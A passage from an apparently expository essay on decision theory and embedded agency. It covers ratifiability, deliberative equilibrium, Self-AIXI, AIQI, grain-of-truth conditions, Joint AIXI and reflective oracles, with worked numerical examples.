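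Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy object that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose by them. Paul Horwich adds that an agent might know both and still not know how they lead to its choice. Eells replied in 1984 with a version in which the agent keeps observing itself as it deliberates. Howard Sobel argued that even then the two theories disagree in some problems, and that when the evidential theory gives the right advice, it does so for the wrong reason.

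Too much self-knowledge is also a problem. If every agent with the urge petted the kitten, an agent that felt the urge would know it was going to pet. Not petting would then have probability zero, and the expected utility of not petting would be undefined. The agent must know enough about itself that its act gives it no further evidence about the parasite, while still being uncertain which act it will choose.

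Eells also applied the defence to Newcomb's problem and concluded that an evidential agent that knows its own beliefs and desires will take both boxes. His conclusion requires the agent to know, before it acts, everything about itself that the predictor used. A predictor that ran the agent's program to the end would have information that the agent lacks until it finishes deliberating.

### Ratifiable decisions

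Richard Jeffrey tried to build the same self-knowledge into the rule itself. He distinguished a final decision from the act that normally follows it, since an agent can decide on one thing and, by a slip, do another. Write $d_b$ for the event that the agent finally decides on $b$. The decision is ratifiable if

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid h, d_b, b] \ge \mathbb{E}[U \mid h, d_b, a] \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

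The agent supposes that it has made a decision, updates its beliefs about the world accordingly, and checks whether it would still want to carry the decision out.

In Newcomb's problem, let the predictor guess decisions with an error rate of 0.01, and let slips be random.

| Final decision | Probability of full box | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 0.99 | 990,000 | 991,000 |
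| Two-box | 0.01 | 10,000 | 11,000 |

An agent that has decided to one-box would rather take both boxes, so only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable. Jeffrey wanted this result because it makes an evidential theory agree with the causal one.

Whether a decision to one-box is ratifiable depends on slips, where the agent does something other than what it decided. If the agent never slips, the value of acting against its decision is undefined. If it can slip and the predictor foresees slips too, the act is still evidence about the prediction after the decision. An agent that has decided to one-box then values one-boxing at 990,000 and two-boxing at 11,000, so its decision is ratifiable. Jeffrey later conceded that ratifiability doesn't always make evidential and causal decision theory agree. Joyce argued in 2007 that the reason for caring about ratifiability is causal, so even where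 it gives the right advice, the result isn't purely evidential.

### Death in Damascus

Some problems have no ratifiable decision. In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978, a man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him the next day. He can stay or ride to Aleppo, and he survives if Death goes to the other city. Death has already predicted where he will be and is usually right.

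Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let Death be right with probability 0.9.

| Final decision | Value of staying in Damascus | Value of going to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 1 | 9 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | 1 |

Once he decides on either city, he would prefer the other. An agent that conditions on its next action avoids this problem. It values both cities at 1, so it may choose either, and it stays in Damascus if the ride costs anything. But once it has decided to stay, it knows that Aleppo is probably safe.

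### Deliberative equilibrium

In a 1990 book, Brian Skyrms treats deliberation as a process in which such second thoughts can come to an end. As Hájek describes it, the agent starts undecided, with a probability for each of its options. It uses those probabilities to calculate each option's expected utility, raises the probability of any option with a higher expected utility than its current mixture of options, and repeats. The process stops at a deliberative equilibrium, where the agent has no reason to adjust the probabilities further.

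Let $q$ be the man's probability of going to Aleppo. Death is there with probability $0.9q + 0.1(1-q)$, so the causal values are

$$9 - 8q \quad \text{for Aleppo}, \qquad 1 + 8q \quad \text{for Damascus}.$$

The two cities have equal value at $q = 1/2$. Suppose he starts at $q = 0.2$ and in each round moves $q$ towards the better city by 1/32 of the difference in value. Aleppo is worth 7.4 and Damascus 2.6, so $q$ rises to 0.35, then to 0.425, and gets closer to 0.5 each round. If he moves by 1/8 of the difference instead, $q$ alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. With small steps and a ride that costs 1, he settles at $q = 7/16$.

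Spohn held that probabilities for acts have no role in decision making, but this procedure relies mainly on them. The man's inclination to go to Aleppo counts against going, because it is evidence that Death will be there. He is therefore not reasoning that he should go because he is likely to.

Frank Arntzenius (2008) builds a decision theory on this process. He takes a mixed decision to be the state of assigning particular probabilities to one's acts when rational deliberation ends. The theory has an evidential and a causal form, and Arntzenius prefers the causal one. He argues that it answers some supposed counterexamples to causal decision theory.

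The man still has to choose a city, and the equilibrium doesn't determine which one. It also overstates his prospects. At $q = 1/2$ each city has a causal value of 5, but he believes that Death is right nine times in ten wherever he goes, so by his own beliefs he can expect only 1. He could expect 5 if he chose by tossing a coin that Death couldn't foresee.

The outcome of deliberation can also depend on how the agent deliberates. In an example from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, the agent may take one of three boxes. Their contents depend on what a predictor expected the agent to do, and here the predictor is never wrong.

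| Box taken | Red predicted | Green predicted | Transparent predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If the agent thinks the three predictions equally likely, red has the highest causal value, about £103. Once it decides on red, it expects green to hold £130 and switches. It then expects green to hold only £70, so it switches to the transparent box and has no reason to switch again. But if it changes its probabilities in small steps from the same starting point, it ends up with a probability of 2/3 for red and 1/3 for green, and values each box at £110. An agent that conditions on its action takes the red box straight away and gets £120, knowing that the green one holds £130.

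## Predicting oneself instead of planning

The man in Damascus used probabilities for his current choice. An agent can also use its self-model to predict its later choices, which even Levi allows. If these predictions are good, the agent doesn't have to plan its later actions.

Planning takes a lot of computation, and an agent that plans afresh after every percept discards most of the work it did at the previous step. AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing programs from Google DeepMind, save some of that work by training a neural network to predict the moves that their search selects, then using the network to guide later searches. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) takes this idea further with an ideal agent called Self-AIXI. Self-AIXI learns about its environment as AIXI does, but it maximises only over its next action and relies on a prediction of its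 own behaviour for everything after that.

### Two mixtures and one maximum

Self-AIXI has a mixture over environments, with weights $w(\nu \mid h)$, and a second mixture over policies, with weights $\omega(\pi \mid h)$. The second mixture is its self-model:

$$\rho(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\pi(a \mid h), \qquad \omega(\pi \mid hae) = \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}.$$

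Percepts change only the weights on environments, and actions change only the weights on policies.

The agent then values each action as if the self-model will choose all later actions. It uses the recursion for a known policy, with the self-model in place of the policy. $Q^{\rho}(h,a)$ denotes the resulting value of an action, and $V^{\rho}(h)$ denotes the average of these values, weighted by the self-model's probabilities.

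Expectimax has a maximum where $V^{\rho}$ has an average. Self-AIXI takes a maximum only once, when it acts:

$$\pi_S(h) \in \arg\max_a Q^{\rho}(h,a).$$

Catt and colleagues point out that the agent needs to know only how well its current behaviour works, which is usually easier to estimate from experience than the value of the best possible behaviour.

### How the self-model catches up

Suppose Professor Procrastinate gets a request from a new student every month and considers one month at a time. The payoffs are the same as before (5 for declining, 10 for accepting and writing the review, and 0 for accepting and not writing it). Her self-model predicts that she will write reviews for the same share of accepted requests as in the past, which so far is six out of ten.

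1. Accepting is worth 10 × 0.6 = 6, which is more than 5, so she accepts.
2. When the review is due, writing it is worth 10 and not writing it 0, so she writes it. Her self-model gave this a probability of only 0.6.
3. Her record is now seven out of eleven, so next month accepting is worth about 6.4.
4. After ninety such months, her record is 96 out of 100, and accepting is worth 9.6.

She accepts reviews without first planning to write them. She chooses to write each one when the time comes, and her self-model learns that she does.

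The general reason is that a maximum is never smaller than an average of the same numbers:

$$\max_a Q^{\rho}(h,a) \;\ge\; \sum_a \rho(a \mid h)\,Q^{\rho}(h,a) = V^{\rho}(h).$$

An agent that takes the best action at every history therefore does at least as well as its self-model predicts, like the earlier agent that departed from a known policy. Computer scientists call this step policy improvement. In most algorithms, a separate instruction then replaces the old policy with the improved one before the next round. Self-AIXI makes this replacement through Bayes' rule, because each action becomes part of the history and shifts weight towards the policies that predicted it. Catt and colleagues add that if the mixture contains every computable policy, the self-model can represent the whole process of evaluation and improvement.

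### The choice she never makes

Now suppose she has written only three of the ten reviews she accepted. Accepting is worth 10 × 0.3 = 3, so she declines and gets 5. Declining doesn't change her record, so she declines every month after that. If she did accept, she would write the review, because writing would then be worth 10 and not writing would be worth 0. Her self-model is wrong, and it stays wrong because only accepting would correct it.

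If she plans two steps ahead, she maximizes over the second choice as well as the first, so accepting is worth 10 and she accepts. After $n$ reviews, her record is $3+n$ out of $10+n$. After five reviews it is 8 out of 15, and from then on she would accept even if she went back to planning one step ahead.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) describes the same trap with an agent that wants to get from one island to another. The agent is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If it doesn't trust itself to swim, it stays on the shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

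The trap remains even if the agent already gives a high probability to its real policy. Suppose the professor's self-model contains two policies. Policy A, with weight 0.99, always declines but would write the review if it ever accepted. Policy B, with weight 0.01, accepts half the time and writes three in ten of the reviews it accepts. To value accepting, the professor conditions on it, which moves all the weight to B because A never accepts. Accepting is then worth 3, so she declines, and her behavior matches policy A perfectly. She knows exactly how her environment works, so her mistake is about herself. It is similar to the mistake that the agent with the random world in the five-and-ten problem made about its environment.

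### What the convergence theorem assumes

The main theorem of Catt and colleagues is that Self-AIXI comes to do as well as AIXI, judged by the environment model the two agents share. Write $V^*(h)$ for the value of acting optimally under that model. Then, on average over the histories that Self-AIXI produces in the true environment,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(h) - V^{\pi_S}(h)\big] \to 0$$

as the history gets longer. The theorem needs four assumptions:

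- The agent discounts geometrically.
- The true environment has positive weight in the mixture over environments.
- Self-AIXI's own policy $\pi_S$ has positive weight in the mixture over policies.
- The policy is "sensible off-policy", a condition on what would happen after actions the agent doesn't take.

The proof has two halves. Since $\pi_S$ is in the mixture, the self-model's predictions along the agent's own histories converge to what the agent really does. The gain from improving a single action, $\max_a Q^{\rho}(h,a) - V^{\rho}(h)$, therefore shrinks to zero on those histories. (One line of the proof treats the value of following $\pi_S$ for ever as equal to the value of following it for one step. In general it is only at least as large, but that is enough.)

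The second half has to get from "no single change helps" to "nothing helps", and this is where the fourth assumption comes in. Let $\Delta(h) = V^*(h) - V^{\rho}(h)$ be the shortfall at $h$, the amount the agent would lose by behaving as its self-model predicts. In the form that the proof uses, the condition is that from some step onwards

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \sum_e \rho(e \mid h,a)\,\Delta(hae)\Big] \le (1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big], \qquad 1+\alpha < \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

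The left side is the average shortfall after the action that makes it largest. The right side uses the action the agent actually takes. If the gain from a single change is below $\beta$, the total shortfall is then below $\beta/(1-\gamma(1+\alpha))$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is $10\beta$ for $\alpha = 0$ and $100\beta$ for $\alpha = 0.1$.

At that discount factor, the shortfall after an action the agent avoids may be at most 11 per cent larger than the shortfall after the action it takes. The professor with policies A and B violates this limit. If each month has two steps, with the payoff at the second, her shortfall after declining is about 21.3, because she will lose 5 in every later month. Her shortfall after accepting is about 32.6, which is 53 per cent larger, because her self-model now predicts that policy B will lose 7 this month and an average of 6 in each later one. Her case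 meets all the other assumptions, and she gets 5 a month for ever, whereas AIXI would get 10.

Catt and colleagues call the condition plausible and conjecture that it holds for Self-AIXI except in some exotic classes of environments. The professor's environment is not exotic, though her self-model is very small. Wyeth objects that the condition nearly assumes the conclusion, since it amounts to knowing that you would swim without ever having jumped in. This seems right to me for these examples, and nobody has yet shown that the condition holds in an interesting case.

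Catt and colleagues also leave open how to construct a class of policies that contains $\pi_S$, which is difficult because $\pi_S$ depends on the mixture it is supposed to belong to. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) later constructed such a class in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, using a device called a reflective oracle. They did not address the off-policy condition, which they say no one had shown to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

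The theorem also compares the two agents by their own beliefs. To compare them by the reward they would actually receive, Catt and colleagues make a second assumption about paths the agent may never take, namely that what Self-AIXI learns on its own histories would correctly predict what happens if it switched to AIXI's policy.

Wyeth tried to replace the off-policy condition with a more transparent one, that the agent starts out nearly certain of the true environment and of its own policy. The post now marks this theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. In the professor's case, raising the weight of policy A from 0.99 to 0.999999 still leaves the value of accepting at 3, and raising it to 1 makes that value undefined.

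### A small experiment

Catt and colleagues also compared two programs on five small games. Both choose actions by simulating possible futures. In these simulations, one program picks its later actions at random, while the other predicts them with a learned self-model. The scores are average rewards per step over the last 2,000 of 10,000 steps.

| Game | Random later actions | Predicted later actions |
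|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The self-model helped in the first three games and made no significant difference in the other two, though each score comes from a single run. Both programs search several steps ahead and explore by taking about 200 random actions over the run. The results suggest that a self-model makes a limited search more efficient, but they don't show whether an agent can do without the search.

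### When the agent is right not to trust itself

The professor's 0.3 was a mistake, but the same number can be correct in other cases. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. Suppose a visit to such a room is worth 10 if the robot behaves and 0 if it doesn't, while staying outside is worth 5. Suppose also that radiation makes the robot misbehave on seven visits in ten.

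A robot that plans by taking the maximum over its future actions values the room at 10, because it assumes that it will follow its plan next time. If its history records its actions but not its plans, its past failures don't change this assumption, so it keeps going in and averages 3. A robot that uses its self-model learns that it misbehaves in that room, values a visit at 3 and stays outside.

Planners can fix this problem, as in a version of AIXI that Wyeth developed with Hutter, where the agent recalculates what it meant to do at each past step and treats the interference as part of the environment. Without such a fix, an agent must trust itself either too much in the radioactive room or too little on the shore. Its self-model gives 0.3 in both cases, and it can find out which case it is in only by visiting the room or jumping.

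### Planning k steps ahead

Meulemans and colleagues allow their embedded agents either to plan optimally or to learn a policy by distillation, which means training a model to predict the choices that planning produces. An agent can also combine the two, by maximising over its next $k$ actions and using the self-model for the rest:

$$V_0(h) = V^{\rho}(h), \qquad V_k(h) = \max_a \sum_e \rho(e \mid h,a)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma V_{k-1}(hae)\big].$$

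With $k = 1$ this is Self-AIXI's calculation, and as $k$ grows it approaches expectimax.

A $k$-step planner can effectively look much further than $k$ steps ahead. If an agent plans five steps and its self-model then learns to predict the resulting choices, the next time it plans five steps it will expect to act afterwards like a five-step planner. Its choices are then at least as good as those of an agent that planned ten steps and then fell back on the original self-model. After $n$ rounds, the effective depth is $nk$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the remaining shortfall from optimal value is at most $\gamma^{nk}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is about 0.12 after four rounds of five-step planning and about 0.66 after four rounds of one-step planning.

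The argument requires the self-model to catch up at every history, including those the agent never reaches. Suppose the professor has to accept, then write a draft, then revise it, and gets 10 only if she does all three. Her self-model gives revising a probability of 0.3. A two-step planner maximizes over accepting and drafting but uses the self-model's prediction for revising. She therefore values accepting at 3 and declines. For any fixed $k$, a task with $k+1$ stages can lead a $k$-step planner to decline in the same way. The agent then never begins the task, so no learning compounds.

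### One belief or two

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues' embedded agent has a single belief about both, so its actions can be evidence about the environment, and its percepts can be evidence about its own policy.

The second kind of evidence could free the professor without her accepting anything. Say she gives a probability of 0.3 to being the reliable type, who always writes the review, and 0.7 to being the unreliable type, who never does. A colleague shows her the result of a personality test that comes out favourable for 90 per cent of reliable people and 20 per cent of unreliable ones. With a single belief she can update on it:

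$$\rho(\text{reliable} \mid \text{favourable}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.66.$$

Accepting is now worth 6.6, and she accepts. In Self-AIXI, the test result is a percept, so it does not change the weights on policies, and accepting is still worth 3.

Wyeth argues that the difference matters less when the classes of hypotheses are broad enough. Suppose every joint hypothesis can be split into a policy and an environment from the two separate classes, and every such pair can be combined into a joint hypothesis. Then each kind of belief gives every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. An agent with separate beliefs can then learn most of what an embedded agent knows, because a policy or an environment may depend on the whole history in any way. But the two kinds of belief can still lead to different choices. The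 professor's two probabilities, 0.3 and 0.66, differ by a factor of little more than two, yet she declines with one and accepts with the other.

### Whether an action is evidence about the policy

Even with separate beliefs, an action tells the agent something about which policy it has. Wyeth and colleagues noticed that the Self-AIXI paper is inconsistent about whether to use this information. Write $Q^{\pi}(h,a)$ for the value of doing $a$ and then following $\pi$. The value of $a$ could be either of these:

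$$\sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\,Q^{\pi}(h,a) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}\,Q^{\pi}(h,a).$$

One equation in the paper uses the first sum, which leaves out the evidence from $a$. According to Wyeth and colleagues, this would make Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal decision theorist, while the second sum makes it an evidential one. They think the use of the first sum was probably a slip, since it doesn't fit the rest of the paper.

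The slip would matter. Suppose the reliable type accepts 90% of requests, the unreliable type accepts 10%, and the professor again assigns the reliable type a probability of 0.3.

| Weights on policies | Value of accepting | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | 3 | 5 |
| Updated on the action | 7.9 | 5 |

The causal version declines and the evidential version accepts. If she simply behaved as her self-model predicts, she would expect

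$$0.3 \times (0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 5) + 0.7 \times (0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 5) = 6.$$

The causal version's best action is worth 5, so taking the maximum makes things worse. The proof of policy improvement needs the average of the action values to equal $V^{\rho}(h)$, which is true only for the second sum.

The evidential version isn't always better. With policies A and B, updating on the action moved all the weight to B and made accepting worth 3. Without the update, accepting would be worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 3 = 9.93, and she would accept. The update helps when accepting really is a sign of reliability, but it hurts when, in the self-model, only somebody unlike her would accept.

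### Predicting returns directly

Self-AIXI still needs an environment model to calculate its values. *A Model-Free Universal AI* removes this model too. For each action, its agent, AIQI, predicts a single number called the return, which is the discounted reward it will collect over the next $H$ steps if it takes that action and then behaves as usual.

AIQI learns from its own history, with past returns written in after the actions that led to them. The difficulty is that a return isn't known until $H$ steps later. The agent therefore writes in a return only every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$, and keeps $N$ separate predictors so that one of them is always due. It rounds each return $z$ down to one of $M$ levels. Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses about returns, and together they give the estimate

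$$\hat{Q}(h,a) = \sum_z z\,\rho(z \mid h,a).$$

The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except when it explores, which it does with probability $\varepsilon$.

Exploration replaces the off-policy condition used for Self-AIXI. A Bayesian predictor becomes accurate on the histories its agent tends to produce. If the agent explores with probability $\varepsilon$ and has $|A|$ actions, every action has a probability of at least $\varepsilon/|A|$, and every sequence of $n$ actions has a probability of at least $(\varepsilon/|A|)^n$. Short departures from the agent's usual behaviour therefore always remain possible, so its predictions must become accurate there too. The proof considers such departures for a limited number of steps, and discounting makes the later steps negligible.

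Exploration would also solve the professor's problem, as it did for the agent in the five-and-ten problem. If she explores in 2 per cent of her choices, then after accepting by chance she writes the review 99 per cent of the time, because she chooses to write whenever she isn't exploring. She therefore learns that accepting is worth about 9.9.

The theorem says that for any tolerance $\theta > 0$, one can set the agent's parameters so that, with probability 1,

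$$\limsup_{t \to \infty}\; \big[V^*(h) - V^{\pi}(h)\big] \le \theta,$$

where $\pi$ is AIQI's policy and both values are for the true environment. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\theta = 0.1$, the conditions allow exploration in at most one step per thousand. They require 1,000 levels of return, a horizon of 66 steps and a gap of at least 104 steps between the returns in the history.

The main assumption, called a grain of truth, is that each mixture includes the true probabilities of AIQI's returns. These probabilities depend on AIQI's policy, and therefore on the mixtures themselves. Reflective oracles can make this assumption hold. The paper applies the same method to a version of Self-AIXI that explores, and proves that it too comes within a tolerance of optimal, without requiring the off-policy condition. The exploration rate limits how small the tolerance can be.

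This improves on the earlier theorem but gives no guarantee about speed. With two actions and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound on the prediction error grows by a factor of 2,000 for each step of a departure, and the proof covers departures of up to 39 steps. The predictor must therefore become accurate enough to offset a factor of more than $10^{128}$.

An agent can also meet the guarantee after a disaster, because the guarantee compares it with the best policy from its current situation. An agent in a pit with no way out is doing as well as possible, though its own exploration may have put it there. Partly for this reason, Catt and colleagues chose a weaker standard for Self-AIXI, noting that agents that become optimal in the stricter sense also die with certainty. AIXI itself doesn't meet the stricter standard, since no deterministic policy can.

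Exploration corrects AIQI's predictions about itself only if AIQI learns from its own history. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that AIQI can fail when it learns from another policy's behaviour, using a task with the same structure as the professor's. In each episode, an agent gets the full reward if it chooses action 1 at every step, nothing if it starts with 1 but later chooses something else, and a small guaranteed reward if it starts with any other action. AIQI learns from records of a policy that usually abandons action 1 partway through. It learns that starting with 1 usually earns nothing, so it takes the small reward, although it could have chosen 1 at every step. Given the same records, AIXI would plan the whole sequence and get the full reward.

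## Whether the agent's beliefs can contain the agent

The convergence theorems for Self-AIXI and AIQI assume a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's mixture gives positive weight to the process that generates its history. That process includes the agent, so it isn't obvious that a suitable mixture exists for an agent meant to learn about almost any world.

### Why convergence needs a grain of truth

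Let $\mu$ be the true process and $w$ its weight in the mixture $\rho$. The other terms of the mixture can't be negative, so for every history

$$\rho(h) \ge w\,\mu(h).$$

If $w$ is 1/1,000, the mixture always gives a history at least a thousandth of its true probability. On a logarithmic scale, the agent can lose at most $\log_2 1000$, or about 10 bits, over its whole life. An agent that kept predicting badly forever would eventually break this bound, because its errors would keep shrinking $\rho(h)$ relative to $\mu(h)$. A theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962 implies that, with probability 1, the agent's predictions of the entire future approach the true probabilities. As Meulemans and colleagues stress, the theorem doesn't require the future to resemble the past.

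The condition can be relaxed a little. It is enough for the agent to give positive probability to everything that has positive probability in reality, even if the truth is not one of its hypotheses.

Without a grain of truth, the agent may never learn. Suppose its two hypotheses are that a coin lands heads with probability 0.75 and that it lands heads with probability 0.25, and it starts with equal weights. The coin actually alternates, starting with heads. After each head, the first hypothesis has weight 0.75, so the agent expects another head with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. It then sees tails, which returns both weights to 0.5, and it makes the same mistake after the next head.

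Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the problem for games in 1993. Each player chooses a best response to its beliefs about the others' policies. For everyone to have a grain of truth, the class of policies the players consider possible must contain those best responses.

Wyeth and colleagues describe a small class of policies that works in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy cooperates until a set step or until another player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. If a player expects the other to start defecting at step 50, its best response is to start at step 49, and that policy is also in the class. But the players have to know the game in advance, and they can consider only one kind of opponent.

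### How diagonalisation pushes the agent out

Larger classes are vulnerable to a diagonal argument, which builds an object that differs from every prediction about it. In the game of matching pennies, for example, two players each choose heads or tails at every step, and both see all earlier choices. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose player 2 gives positive weight to every deterministic policy that a program can compute and cares only about winning the current round.

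1. Suppose a program can compute player 2's policy.
2. A program can then also compute the policy "work out what player 2 will do now, and do the same".
3. This policy is in player 2's class. If player 1 follows it, player 2 has a grain of truth, and its predictions of player 1 converge to certainty.
4. From some step on, player 2 therefore chooses the opposite of what player 1 chooses.
5. But player 1 always matches player 2, which is a contradiction. So no program can compute player 2's policy.

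To predict every member of the class, player 2 has to be more powerful than any of them, so its own policy is outside the class. Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding that policy leads to a loop when both players are learning. If player 1 now considers the new policy possible, its beliefs change and so does its best response, which may lie outside player 2's class. Adding that response changes player 2's beliefs, and the process repeats. The players need a class that is already a fixed point, with all the best responses inside it.

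More computing power doesn't help either. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that tells a program whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A player with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that such a player can't in general predict another player with the same device.

### Levels of computability

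"Not computable" covers several degrees of difficulty, and AIXI's beliefs and its choices have different ones.

| Level | What a program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Print the exact answer and stop | Whether 91 is prime |
| Estimable | Reach any precision one asks for | The square root of 2 |
| Lower semicomputable | Print lower bounds that rise towards the answer, with no indication of how close they are | The probability that a randomly chosen program stops |
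| Limit-computable | Print guesses that converge to the answer, possibly changing direction on the way | Whether a given program ever stops |

In the last example, the program starts with the guess "no" and changes it to "yes" if the other program stops. The guess changes at most once, but someone who sees a "no" can't tell whether it is final.

AIXI's mixture is lower semicomputable because one can run all the candidate programs in parallel, adding each one's contribution when it produces the percepts in question, and the running total never decreases. To predict the next percept, AIXI divides one such total by another. Both totals can rise as the computation continues, so their ratio can rise or fall, and in general it is only limit-computable.

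AIXI's policy is not lower semicomputable. If it were, and AIXI always chose a single action, one could compute that action by raising the lower bounds on the action probabilities until a bound passed 0.5. AIXI's hypotheses are all lower semicomputable environments, so they do not include a world that contains another AIXI.

An approximately optimal version of AIXI is limit-computable. A program can keep improving its estimate of each action's value, and switch from its current choice only when another action looks better by more than some tolerance $\varepsilon$. Once all the estimates are close to their limits, the program switches at most once more, and it ends with an action within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Without the tolerance, it could switch between two tied actions forever. According to a 2018 result that Wyeth and Hutter cite, exact AIXI may be as hard as the next level up, $\Delta^0_3$,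 where each of the program's guesses is itself the limit of a sequence of guesses.

### Joint AIXI

A single AIXI in an ordinary environment doesn't need to be in its own hypothesis class, because it has no hypotheses about its actions. The most direct way to embed it is to let one universal mixture predict both actions and percepts. Wyeth and Hutter call the result Joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed without proof that it fails.

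Its beliefs are

$$\rho(h) = \sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h), \qquad \text{for example with } w_i = \frac{1}{i(i+1)},$$

where the $\nu_i$ are all the lower semicomputable distributions over whole histories. A program may stop writing at some point, so the probabilities that $\nu_i$ gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than one. Joint AIXI uses $\rho(e \mid h,a) = \rho(hae)/\rho(ha)$ as its environment model and plans with expectimax. Its actions shift its weights, so it is action-evidential. Wyeth and Hutter concede that it is rather short-sighted, since it doesn't condition on the later actions it intends to take.

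One test of Joint AIXI uses an environment that returns each action as the next percept. AIXI learns this whatever it does, because its mixture includes the hypothesis that percepts copy actions, and strange actions don't reduce that hypothesis's weight. But for some sequence of actions, the probability Joint AIXI gives to the correct percept keeps falling below a fixed number less than 1, so the product of these probabilities over the whole sequence is zero.

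Every hypothesis now has to predict the actions too, so one that predicts percepts well can lose weight for predicting actions badly. Take two hypotheses under which percepts copy actions. The first gives every action a probability of 0.5 and never stops. The second gives the actions the agent takes a probability of 0.9, but before each percept it stops with probability 0.1. In every cycle, the first hypothesis's weight is multiplied by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the second's by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After ten cycles, the odds of the first against the second are less than a hundredth of what they were. The agent then gives the right percept a probability of about 0.9 and the end of the history a probability of about 0.1.

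In this small example, one could add a third hypothesis that predicts the actions equally well and never stops. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem relies on an adversary who chooses an incomputable sequence of actions for which the mixture contains no such hypothesis.

They also prove that normalising the mixture, which means rescaling its probabilities for the next symbol to add to one, lets the agent learn every deterministic environment in AIXI's class under any sequence of actions. Rescaling would not help if Joint AIXI expected the wrong percept in the copying environment, so its error there must be that it assigns the missing probability to there being no next percept at all. Whether normalising also works in environments with chance is an open question.

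The adversary is a strong assumption, because Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never choose the ones that confuse it. Nobody knows whether it behaves well in reasonable environments. It isn't guaranteed to have a grain of truth about its own actions, because it isn't one of the programs it considers possible.

### How a reflective oracle answers

Fallenstein and colleagues start with programs that can toss coins and consult an oracle $O$. A query is a pair $(M, p)$, where $M$ is one of these programs and $p$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks, roughly, whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle is reflective if

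- it answers 1 whenever $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$,
- it answers 0 whenever that probability is less than $p$.

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. Its answers to separate calls are independent. The program $M$ may query the same oracle, even about $M$ itself.

Now let $M$ query the oracle about whether $M$ is more likely than not to output 1, and then output the opposite of the oracle's answer. (A program can contain a description of itself, by Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem.) Let $x$ be the probability that the oracle returns 1. Then $M$ outputs 1 with probability $1-x$.

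| Probability $x$ of answering 1 | Probability that $M$ outputs 1 | Answer that the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle row is consistent. The oracle has to answer 0 or 1 with equal probability, so $M$ outputs 1 half the time. If the threshold in $M$'s query were 0.7 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.3, and $M$ would output 1 with probability exactly 0.7.

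For all queries at once, the existence proof has the same form.

1. Assign a probability of answering 1 to every query.
2. Work out how likely each program is to output 1 if the oracle answers that way.
3. See which answers the rules then allow.
4. Look for an assignment that is among those it allows.

Without random answers, the required answer would jump from 1 to 0 at the threshold, and no value of $x$ in the table would match it. Allowing every probability at the threshold fills the gap. The set of allowed assignments is then never empty and contains everything between any two of its members, and any limit of allowed assignments is also allowed. Shizuo Kakutani's theorem, which Ky Fan extended to infinitely many dimensions, then guarantees a fixed point.

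### Choosing an action with the oracle

An agent can't safely predict a world by simulating it if the world contains agents that are simulating it in turn. Fallenstein and colleagues have it ask the oracle instead. For two actions, 0 and 1, with utilities between 0 and 1, let $E$ be a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{action } 1] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{action } 0] + 1}{2}.$$

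The probability that $E$ outputs 1 is above 0.5 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent sends the query $(E, 1/2)$ and takes the action the oracle answers with. In their example, action 0 pays \$20 and action 1 pays \$15. Dividing by 25 gives utilities of 0.8 and 0.6, so $E$ outputs 1 with probability 0.4, the oracle answers 0, and the agent gets \$20. With more than two actions, the agent compares them two at a time.

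Their agent is causal. It calculates each expected utility by replacing its own output with the action it is evaluating. The method works just as well for an agent that instead conditions on the action, as long as that agent can use the oracle to estimate the conditional values.

### A class that contains its own best responses

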